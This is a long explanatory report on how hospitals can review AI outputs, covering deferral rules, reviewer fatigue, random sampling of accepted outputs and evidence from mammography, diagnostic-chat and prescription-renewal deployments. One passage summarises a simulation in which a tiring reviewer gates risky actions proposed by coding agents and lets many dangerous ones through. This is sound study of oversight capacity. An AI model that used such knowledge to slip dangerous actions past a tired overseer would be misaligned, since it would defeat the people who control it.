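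Asking reviewers how sure they feel is less useful. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study of difficult eye cases in which clinicians became more confident after using an AI, even when it had led them to change a right answer to a wrong one. Reviewers may also accept recommendations they doubt. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

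### Matching the design to the output

Most of these experiments asked people to choose an answer while they could see the AI's suggestion. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) warn in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that such results may not carry over to systems that play a different role in a clinic. They add that clinicians may use part of a recommendation, and that a wrong diagnosis can still prompt a useful test or an early follow-up. For example, a doctor who wrongly suspects pneumonia because of an AI may order a scan that reveals the real problem. This is a fair criticism of scoring only the first diagnosis, but it is little reassurance when the AI calls an abnormal heart sound normal, because the doctor may then order no tests.

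Some designs also can't be used with some outputs. A nurse can't record her judgement before a sepsis alert appears, because the alert is what prompts her to assess the patient for sepsis. She could at least examine the patient before opening the detailed score, if that doesn't delay treatment. Judging first suits scans and heart recordings better, since a clinician may have to examine each one anyway.

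Before a doctor sees the AI's draft reply to a patient, the screen could show the patient's message and medication list and ask the doctor to note in a few words what the reply must mention. Having the doctor write a complete reply first would defeat the purpose of the draft. A doctor who typed "blood thinner, no ibuprofen" would be more likely to notice if the draft omitted that warning. If this step added 20 seconds to a three-minute review, a doctor with two hours for messages could check 36 drafts instead of 40. Nobody appears to have tested this design, so a hospital should try it on drafts with known omissions before adopting it.

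## Reducing the number of outputs that need review

A well-designed screen can help a reviewer catch more of the AI's errors, but it often makes each review longer. A hospital with few reviewers can also send them fewer outputs. One way to do this is deferral, where the system acts on the answers that are probably right and sends the rest to a person. Deferral is possible only where the law lets software act on its own, so an insurer in California can't use it for refusals, however accurate its software is.

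Researchers have developed good rules for deferral but have tested them mostly on simulated reviewers. The best clinical evidence comes from breast screening, where a large Swedish trial used an AI's score to decide whether one radiologist or two should read each scan.

### Weighing an error against a review

The basic rule is to send an output to a reviewer if accepting the AI's answer would cost more, on average, than reviewing it. If p is the chance that the AI is right, c is the cost of an error and r is the cost of a review, the system should defer when:

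(1 − p) × c > r, which is the same as p < 1 − r/c

Suppose an error costs $100 and a review costs $5. If an output has a 90% chance of being right, accepting it without review costs $10 on average, so it should go to a reviewer. At 98%, accepting it costs only $2, so the system can act on it. The cut-off is 1 − 5/100, or 95%.

The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the harm from an error to the effort of a review. A hospital can estimate this ratio by asking its clinicians how many reviews they would do to prevent one such error. An answer of 20 gives a cut-off of 95%, and an answer of 200 gives 99.5%. The answer should differ between kinds of output, because a wrong appointment time does less harm than a missed drug interaction.

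### Adding the queue

The cost of a review also depends on how busy the reviewer is, since each output added to the queue delays those behind it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the best rule for this situation. If b outputs are already waiting and M(b) is the cost of adding one more, the system should defer when the AI's chance of being right is below:

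1 − M(b)/c

M(b) includes the reviewer's time and the expected cost of all the extra waiting. It rises as the queue grows, so the cut-off falls. In the table, an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, plus 3 for each output waiting. Real costs would not rise so evenly.

| Outputs waiting | Cost of adding one more, M(b) | Cut-off | An output with a 90% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95% | Goes to the reviewer |
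| 2 | 11 | 89% | The system accepts it |
| 5 | 20 | 80% | The system accepts it |
| 10 | 35 | 65% | The system accepts it |

This rule minimises the total cost, but a hospital may have good reasons not to follow it fully. Two patients with identical outputs could be treated differently because one arrived on a busy afternoon. The model also limits the length of the queue, and when the queue is full, the system has to accept the AI's answer even if it is probably wrong. A safer version would set a minimum, such as 90%, below which an output always goes to a person. The hospital would then respond to a long queue by calling in another reviewer.

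Saketos and colleagues tested their method on mathematics problems and medical exam questions, with simulated experts. The tests penalized an error only four times as heavily as a review, which implies a cut-off of at most about 69%. Few hospitals would let software act on a medical answer with a 70% chance of being right.

### Confidence scores that don't match accuracy

The rule needs a good estimate of the AI's chance of being right. In the same tests, a language model answered each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed was its confidence score. On the mathematics problems, answers with more agreement were more often right. On the medical questions, agreement was almost useless below 100%. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

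A designer who took full agreement to mean near certainty would have accepted all of those answers, but with a cut-off of 80%, all of them should have gone to a reviewer. On the medical questions, a system that took the scores at face value incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best system that learned the AI's real accuracy from the experts' answers. The language models were very small, and a larger one might give more reliable scores. A hospital still has to check, using its own cases, how often answers with each score are right.

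### Reviewers who make mistakes

Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts always give the correct answer. Real reviewers miss many of an AI's errors and sometimes overturn its right answers, which makes review worth less. If a reviewer corrects a share d of the AI's errors and changes a share f of its right answers to wrong ones, and both kinds of mistake cost c, a review is worthwhile when:

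(1 − p) × d × c − p × f × c > M(b)

Suppose again that an error costs 100 and adding an output to the queue costs 5. If the reviewer corrects half of the errors and overturns 2% of the right answers, the cut-off falls from 95% to about 87%. For an output with a 90% chance of being right, review saves 5 on average by correcting errors but loses 1.8 by introducing them, and the net gain of 3.2 is less than the cost of adding the output to the queue. If the reviewer overturns 20% of the right answers, as the radiologists did in the mammogram experiment with invented suggestions, the cut-off falls to 64%.

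The formula only compares the AI with the hospital's current reviewer, so these lower cut-offs do not justify relying on the AI. If an AI with a 13% chance of error is too dangerous to use without review, and the reviewer does little to reduce that risk, the hospital needs a better reviewer or should not use the AI for that task.

### Sharing cases among several reviewers

A team of reviewers makes the choice harder, because the best reviewer for a case may already have too much to do. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that many earlier methods ignore limits on reviewers' workloads. If one expert is better than the AI and all her colleagues, those methods would send her every case.

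The DeCCaF method uses one model to estimate the chance that the AI is right about a case and another to estimate the chance that each reviewer would be. It then looks for the set of assignments with the lowest total cost of errors that keeps every reviewer within a daily or hourly limit.

Assigning cases together can give a better result than assigning them one by one. Suppose Anna and Ben can each take one more case. Anna has a 95% chance of getting the first case right and a 90% chance with the second. Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. If the system gives the first case to the better reviewer, Anna takes it and Ben gets the second, for an average of 1.55 right answers. If Ben takes the first and Anna the second, the average is 1.80, because Anna's advantage over Ben is much larger on the second case.

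The researchers tested DeCCaF on bank fraud, with teams of nine simulated analysts. On average it reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% compared with the alternatives. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software. The method works best when many cases are available at once, so it suits a day's list of scans better than sepsis alerts, which arrive one at a time and can't be held until more arrive.

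DeCCaF has two features that would still be useful in a hospital. It can learn from records in which only one person judged each case, as most hospital records are. Its work limits can also change from day to day, so a manager can enter the staff who are on duty. Alves and colleagues recommend training the AI on all cases, including those it will normally defer, because an AI trained only on the cases it keeps would do badly if a reviewer were ill and it had to handle her cases as well.

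### Reviewers who get tired

A fixed limit ignores how a reviewer's accuracy changes over a shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead models her accuracy as changing with the number of cases she has handled. In the simulation, her accuracy rises over the first few cases as she warms up, then falls, slowly at first and later faster, until it reaches a minimum. In one example, it starts at 80%, rises to 95% and eventually falls to 50%. The simulation assumes that only the cases sent to her tire her, and that she fully recovers between sessions but not during them.

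The FALCON system learns from both the image and the reviewer's workload so far when to send her a case. If the AI has an 85% chance of being right about a scan, the system should send it to the reviewer early in the session, when she would be right 95% of the time, but keep it once her accuracy has fallen to 70%. Across four collections of images, including slides of bowel tissue, FALCON was more accurate than the other deferral methods tested for any given share of cases sent to the reviewer.

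FALCON's better performance is unsurprising, since the simulated reviewer tired in the way FALCON was designed to handle. Her mistakes also depended only on her workload, so when tired she was as likely to misread an easy image as a difficult one. A real radiologist would probably still read the easy ones correctly. There is a little support for the warm-up from TREWS, the sepsis system at Johns Hopkins, where clinicians who had recently dealt with an alert were more likely to judge the next one in time.

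*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, simulated a similar problem for AI agents that write and run code. The test used 125 proposed actions, such as deleting files, 83 of which Turan judged dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Software gave each action a risk score, allowed those below a threshold and sent the rest to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews. Each review after that lowered the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

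| Reviews before she tires | Share of actions sent to her at the best setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through if she gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer every action let through more danger than sending her about two thirds of them, because harmless actions used up the attention she needed for harmful ones. But this result follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed and did not measure in people. If she tires after 25 reviews, the curve alone implies that she would miss about half of a list of 125.

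The simulation also includes no breaks for the reviewer. If she stayed fresh for 50 reviews and could recover overnight, a manager could spread the 125 actions over three days, about 42 a day, and she would miss none. Three reviewers could do the same in one day. Sending fewer outputs is the best response to fatigue only when the hospital can't add staff or time and the software is good at choosing which outputs to leave out. Turan's software was poor at this. To avoid allowing any dangerous action, it had to send the reviewer nearly all the safe ones too.

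### Outputs that nobody checks

When a system accepts an answer without review, nobody finds out whether the answer was right. Reviewers check only the outputs the system defers, which are the ones the AI was least sure of. If they find that 20% of these are wrong, the hospital has learned almost nothing about the error rate among the accepted ones.

This can lock in an early mistake. Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time at a certain confidence score, and the cut-off is 95%. The first ten answers with that score will all be right about one time in five. A system that uses the average so far will then estimate the accuracy at 100% and accept every later answer with that score without review, so the estimate will never be corrected. A system that used simple averages had this problem in tests by Saketos and colleagues. An estimate that starts too low does less harm. If several of the first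 ten answers are wrong, the system keeps sending answers with that score to reviewers, and their results soon improve the estimate.

Their formula assumes the lowest accuracy that the evidence reasonably allows. In a run of 100,000 questions, it estimates accuracy at only about 25% after ten right answers out of ten. The AI would need more than 270 right answers in a row before the estimate reached 95%. This requires many reviews at first, but it makes a lucky start much less dangerous.

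However, they also assume that the AI's accuracy at each score never changes. A hospital can't assume that, because a software update or a faulty microphone could make the AI less accurate after the system has begun to accept its answers. Random sampling protects against this by sending a reviewer a small share of the answers the system would have accepted, for as long as the system is in use.

For example, a system might accept 1,000 outputs a week and send 50 for review. Reviewing them takes two and a half hours at three minutes each. If 2% of the accepted outputs are wrong, the sample will contain about one error a week. After ten weeks the reviewer will have checked 500 outputs and found about ten errors, and the hospital can be fairly confident that the true rate is between 1% and 4%. If a fault raised the rate to 20%, the next week's sample would contain about ten errors, and somebody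 should notice. If a reviewer finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen outputs, the true rate is probably below 1%.

The computer has to choose the sample, because reviewers who pick outputs that look odd will overestimate the error rate, and a hospital that waits for complaints will underestimate it. Where the task allows, the reviewer should reach her own answer before seeing the AI's. Seeing it first could lead her to miss errors, which would then count as right answers. The hospital can sample more heavily where mistakes are dangerous, for example by checking one in ten replies about new symptoms and one in a hundred about appointments.

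### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

Screening programs in Europe usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, a practice called double reading. This catches cancers that one reader would miss, but it takes a lot of specialist time, and nearly all the scans are normal. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI could select which women's scans needed a second reader. The trial reduced the number of second readings, and at least one radiologist still read every scan.

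*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of scans would receive each score. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also flagged the top 1% of scans, and radiologists had instructions to call these women back for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

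The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scans scoring 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were instructed to read the scan before switching the marks on. The software failed for 342 women, whose scans went to ordinary double reading.

The table gives the main results, with the numbers of false alarms and interval cancers calculated from the published figures. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one.

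| | With AI (53,043 women) | Double reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |

The number of readings fell by 44%. Hours probably fell somewhat less, since most of the second readings the trial dropped were of easy scans, which take less time. Despite the fewer readings, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and false alarms barely rose. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which Sánchez summarises, had found a smaller difference that could have been due to chance.

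Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some would never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. About half of these were the highest grade, and none of the increase was in the lowest grade. The other 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. These features make it more likely that early detection helped these women, though the trial did not measure deaths.

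Interval cancers are a better test of whether it was safe to drop the second reader, because they include the cancers that a single radiologist wrongly cleared. They were the trial's main outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That is 12% fewer with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

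The researchers had decided in advance that a rise in interval cancers of up to 20% would be acceptable, so the trial met its aim. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* (2026) described the result as a 12% reduction, but chance could easily explain the difference. The trial therefore did not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

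The trial also found that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while the share of healthy women correctly cleared stayed at 98.5%. The rise in sensitivity came mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have appeared within two years. Some would have turned up at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused trouble. Follow-up over several screening rounds could show how many belong to each group.

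MASAI is strong evidence for combining AI scores and marks with fewer second readings, but it can't show how much each part contributed. The scores and marks may have helped radiologists find more cancers than they missed by dropping most second readings. If so, keeping both readers and adding the AI might have found even more, at a higher cost. A hospital that used the score only to remove second readers, without showing the marks, should not expect the same results.

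The cut-off may also depend on the version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of old scans, found that the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the scans for the remaining cancers, which were about one in eight with the older version and one in fifteen with the newer one. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of the scans from women who later had an interval cancer. Some of those cancers may not have been visible yet, but a second reader can't help find the visible ones if the AI doesn't send her the scans.

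A simpler arrangement is to let the AI replace one of the two radiologists for every woman screened. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which this arrangement found 4% more cancers (95% confidence interval from no change to 9% more). The review advises against averaging ScreenTrustCAD's result with MASAI's because the two studies addressed different questions.

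### Screening with AI in Germany

Germany's PRAIM study was more than four times as large as MASAI but had a much weaker design. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists still read every scan, and each chose whether to use AI support. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used it.

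The AI tagged 57% of all scans as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist using the AI judged one of these scans normal, the AI showed a warning and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to decide whether to change the assessment. In the AI group, the warning appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077, and 204 of these women had cancer. The researchers say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have spotted some of them.

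The adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists called back slightly fewer women in the AI group, though the difference could be due to chance.

The adjustment matters because the radiologists did not choose the AI screen at random. They could see the "normal" tags in their list before opening a scan. Some read the tagged scans on the AI screen and switched to their usual software for the others, partly because it had better tools for comparing images. The AI group therefore had more of the easy scans, and the researchers had to abandon their original analysis.

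Before adjustment, the detection rate was only about 8% higher in the AI group, so more than half of the reported gain depends on the statistical correction. The correction is sensible, since a group with easier scans should contain fewer cancers. But it accounted only for the pair of radiologists and whether the scan had a "normal" tag. Radiologists may still have used the AI screen more for some kinds of untagged scans than for others. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a fake intervention that should have had no effect. The difference was close to zero, but the margin of error was about 11 points either way, so the check can't rule out a bias large enough to explain much of the gain.

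PRAIM found one additional cancer per 1,000 women. About 60% of these extra cancers were in situ, compared with fewer than a third in MASAI. The 2025 paper had no results on interval cancers. Staff from Vara, which makes the software, helped carry out the study.

The PRAIM study did not measure how much work AI would save. Radiologists using the AI spent an average of 39 seconds on scans it tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others, but the study had no reading times without AI for comparison. The 57% cut in readings it reports is a calculation for a hypothetical program in which nobody reads the scans tagged as normal. In that calculation, radiologists would still have found more cancers with AI than without it.

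The calculation leaves out any cancers that the AI and both radiologists missed, and random sampling alone wouldn't find them. Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 scans tagged as normal, or about one in 5,800, but the "normal" tag may have led some of them to look less carefully. Only the interval cancers can show how many cancers were missed.

### Using the screening results elsewhere

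Breast screening is unusually well suited to reducing review. Programs started with two readers, so they could remove one and still have a person look at every scan. Most other AI outputs have only one reviewer. A doctor who checks a draft reply, for example, is the only person who sees it before the patient does. MASAI's result is therefore most relevant to tasks that two people now check. A hospital where two pharmacists check every chemotherapy order could test whether software can identify the orders that need only one check.

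Cancer is also rare among women who come for screening, which makes it much safer to trust an AI when it classifies a scan as normal. Suppose an AI wrongly clears 10% of women with cancer and correctly clears 60% of healthy women. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, about one in 1,000 of the women it clears will have the disease. In a clinic for women who have found a lump, 100 in 1,000 might have cancer. The same AI would then be wrong about one in 55 of the women it cleared, so a cut-off that is safe for screening may be dangerous in that clinic.

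Cancer registries reveal many of a screening program's mistakes by recording women who become ill after a clear result. An error in a drafted reply can go unnoticed, because a patient who follows bad advice about ibuprofen and has a bleed may go to a different hospital, where nobody sees the message. Doctors therefore need to review a random sample of drafts from the first day, checking each against the patient's medication list. Even that would not reveal an omission like the nurses' feeding concern in the discharge example, because the missing fact isn't in the record.

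MASAI's radiologists were also experienced. Fourteen of the 16 had read screening scans for more than five years, and 11 read over 5,000 a year. They used one AI system and one make of mammography machine in one region of Sweden. A less experienced radiologist reading alone might miss more of the cancers that a second reader would have caught.

Urgency limits deferral too. A screening scan can wait until the next day for a second reader, but a sepsis alert can't. Someone also has to examine the patient after a sepsis alert, so the system can't resolve it by accepting its own answer.

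Several parts of the Swedish design should work for almost any output. The AI's score determined only how much review a scan received, and about a tenth of scans got the extra reader, so managers could plan the staffing. The radiologists looked at the scan before they saw the AI's marks. When the software failed, scans got more review instead of less, a fallback that is easier to arrange in advance than to improvise during an outage.

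The size of the trial will be harder to copy. The researchers calculated that they needed 100,000 women to rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers, because these affect fewer than two women in 1,000. A hospital with 5,000 chemotherapy orders a year would take 20 years to collect 100,000 orders. It could join with other hospitals, or keep the second check on a random share of orders and count the errors the second pharmacist finds. If she finds no serious errors in 300 low-risk orders, the rate among such orders is probably below 1%. A 1% rate across all 5,000 orders would still mean 50 serious errors a year.

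## Letting less-trained staff act, or the system act alone

The Swedish trial could drop most second readings because every scan still had a first reader, but many clinics don't have even one trained reader. A remote clinic may have a nurse, a camera and a specialist several hours away, and better deferral rules won't help patients the specialist never sees. The clinic can ask a distant specialist to review the work later, let less-trained staff act with advice from an AI, or, for a few narrow tasks, let the software act alone.

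### A doctor reviews the AI's interview afterwards

One way to supervise an AI that talks to patients is to watch it live. On a service called Mo, for example, a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes, so a doctor must be available whenever a patient is online. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to avoid this. Its system, g-AMIE, interviews the patient by text but may not give them a diagnosis or suggest treatment. It then writes a structured note with likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care doctor later reads the note and transcript, makes edits, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

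Google, which built the system, ran the study with actors playing the patients in 60 cases. In each case, g-AMIE, an early-career doctor, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant each interviewed the patient, and none of them were allowed to give advice. Twenty doctors with more experience reviewed the results without knowing who had done each interview.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time that doctors had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. If a consultation takes 20 minutes and a review takes 12, a doctor can handle 40 patients instead of 24 in an eight-hour day. This estimate is rough because it compares two studies, neither of which took place in a working clinic. Doctors in the g-AMIE study also said that reviewing and editing the notes took a lot of effort.

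The AI did well, but the review added little. An automated grader found that g-AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 82% of cases, compared with 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53% for the early-career doctors. Independent doctors also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses higher. The published percentages imply that the reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Edits improved the early-career doctors' diagnoses in 12 cases.

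These ratings may undervalue the review. A good diagnosis has more room to get worse than to get better, and the reviewers had no training in the task. Many of their edits removed invented details or told the patient to seek more urgent care, which a diagnosis score would not measure. But the independent doctors also judged that the reviewer had not edited the patient's message appropriately in 43% of g-AMIE's cases.

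The transcript lets a reviewer check the AI's summary. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and so wrongly treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. But the transcript can't show a symptom nobody asked about. g-AMIE covered 64% of the warning symptoms on the examiners' lists, more than either group of clinicians, although even a good clinician would not ask about all of them. Reviewers couldn't examine the patient or ask a quick question, and some said they wanted more ways to contact patients.

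An AMIE system has since interviewed real patients at a primary care clinic. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that supervisors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, and that the AI's diagnoses and plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors. But the supervisors were watching in real time, so the study doesn't show that it would be safe to review conversations only after they end.

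### Specialists check photographs of the mouth

In eastern Taiwan, where specialists in oral cancer are scarce, trained staff without specialist qualifications photographed people's mouths at community screening events. *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the software these staff used. The software rejected poor photographs, allowing up to three attempts at each view, and then labelled any lesion green, yellow or red, with red meaning that the person should see a specialist.

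The 602 participants had 4,283 usable photographs. The software gave 68 lesions a red label, and specialists agreed that 12 of them were high-risk. They also found four high-risk lesions that the software had not labelled red. The reported accuracy for red labels was 98.5%, but so few lesions were high-risk that software that never gave a red label would have scored 99.6% on the same data.

Three specialists checked all the photographs, so the study saved them no work. The table gives estimates of what would have happened if they had checked only the lesions with certain labels.

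| What the specialists check | Items to check | High-risk lesions found |
|---|---|---|
| Every usable photograph | 4,283 photographs | 16 |
| Red and yellow labels | about 413 lesions | 13 |
| Red labels only | 68 lesions | 12 |

Checking only the red labels would remove nearly all of the work but miss a quarter of the 16 high-risk lesions. Checking the yellow labels too would mean six times as many checks and find one more high-risk lesion. With so few high-risk lesions, the software's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It could also be lower than it appears, because the specialists saw the software's labels and may have missed some of the lesions it missed.

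A distant specialist might still spare most of the 56 people with false alarms a journey by looking at the 68 photographs before anyone travels. She can't do this for the 11% of all photographs that stayed unusable after three attempts. Liu and colleagues excluded these from the analysis, but a screening program would have to arrange for someone to examine those people's mouths. The study did not measure how long the specialists' work took.

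### Clinical officers with an AI checking their work

Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide much of Kenya's primary care. They see patients alone, often with no senior colleague to ask. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of its officers a tool called AI Consult that reads their notes as they type. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions that include Kenyan guidelines.

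The officer decides first and the AI then checks her decision for mistakes, which reverses the usual order of review. If it finds none, a green tick appears. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that she may open or ignore. A red warning covers the screen until she acknowledges it, but she can still keep her plan.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains why small design details mattered. The developers first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. The tool now runs whenever the officer moves on from an important field. The developers added the green tick because officers were waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

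Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its officers in early 2025, and the study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Doctors who didn't know which officers had the tool rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. After a one-month introduction, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that about 49% of visits with the tool had a treatment error, compared with about 57% without it. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, which makes these rates uncertain. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

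The software had little effect without active management. In the first month, officers with the tool left almost as many problems that trigger a red warning unresolved as officers without it. Penda then sent colleagues to coach the officers with the tool and told each of them how they ranked against their peers. The share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, while the comparison group's rate stayed at about 40%. Penda also made the tool faster, so coaching may not explain the whole improvement.

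*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a separate trial that measured patient outcomes. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at the 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no clear benefit to patients. Its results make a large benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

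Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool. Better plans may not have changed outcomes within two weeks because many primary care patients recover anyway. Penda's existing quality checks may also have left less to improve. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to follow the advice.

A panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings. It rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 72% of cases. A newer model might give better advice, but that alone wouldn't make officers follow it.

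A clinical officer can check some things that the AI can't, such as how a child's chest sounds and whether the clinic has a drug in stock. But if the AI suggests a disease she has never treated, she may be unable to tell whether it is right. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her recognise a possible heart defect in a baby she would otherwise have sent home. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. Although no specialist reviewed her routine visits, this baby needed one, so a tool that finds more cases of serious illness can increase the demand for specialists.

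### Software that replaces the reader

In its 2021 guidelines on screening for tuberculosis, the World Health Organization said that software could replace human readers of digital chest X-rays for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation was conditional and rested on low-certainty evidence. The software scores each X-ray, and people whose scores are above a threshold need a further test, usually on sputum, before a diagnosis.

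Letting software read chest X-rays alone moves work from radiologists to the laboratory. Suppose a program X-rays 1,000 people, of whom 10 have tuberculosis, and the software flags 9 of those 10 and 20% of the others. The laboratory then has 207 people to test. If it can test only 100, the program must either raise the software's threshold for flagging an X-ray, and miss more cases, or find more laboratory capacity. A lung tumour may also go unnoticed if the software looks only for tuberculosis and no person sees the X-ray.

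Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can prevent blindness. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a doctor reading them, whether the patient should see an eye specialist. Staff at an ordinary clinic can take the photographs. The FDA's decision covered one question with two main answers: refer the patient or screen again in a year.

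Conditions in a clinic can still keep accurate software from working well. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, Beede and colleagues (2020) studied nurses in Thailand who used a Google system to screen for the disease. Poor lighting spoiled many photographs, and the software rejected them. Nurses then had to retake the photograph or refer the patient to a specialist, sometimes when they could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections made patients wait longer. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral could mean a long and unnecessary journey.

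A clinic should therefore count rejected photographs as part of the specialist's workload. If 1,000 people come for screening and the software refers 10% of those it can grade, a specialist sees 100 patients when every photograph is usable. If the software rejects 20% of patients' photographs and the clinic refers all of those patients too, she sees 280. Taking the photographs in a darker room or with a better camera might then save her more time than improving the model.

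### Withdrawing review from prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying to withdraw doctors' review in stages. Its pilot lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs for long-term conditions. A patient answers questions online, and the system either recommends a renewal or sends the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. State and federal law would not ordinarily allow an AI system to renew prescriptions this way, but the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the requirements and that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

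Published accounts disagree about when doctors in Utah may stop reviewing the AI's prescription renewals. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, after which the system acts alone for that class. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, gives the same number but adds that doctors will then check a random sample of about 10%. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) instead says the first 250 patients are reviewed. Healthesystems also counts patients, and adds a second phase in which doctors review decisions on the next 1,000 patients after the system has made them.

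If the limit is 250 patients in total, the first phase may include only one or two patients for the average drug, and none for some. If doctors instead check 250 prescriptions in a class and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors in that class is probably below 1.2%. Either way, reaching a fixed number of cases is a poor reason to end review unless there is also a limit on how many errors the doctors may find.

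The pilot has not reduced the number of reviews doctors do so far, because they still check every recommendation. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase after the state published five months of results in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the cases sent to them had not needed a doctor.

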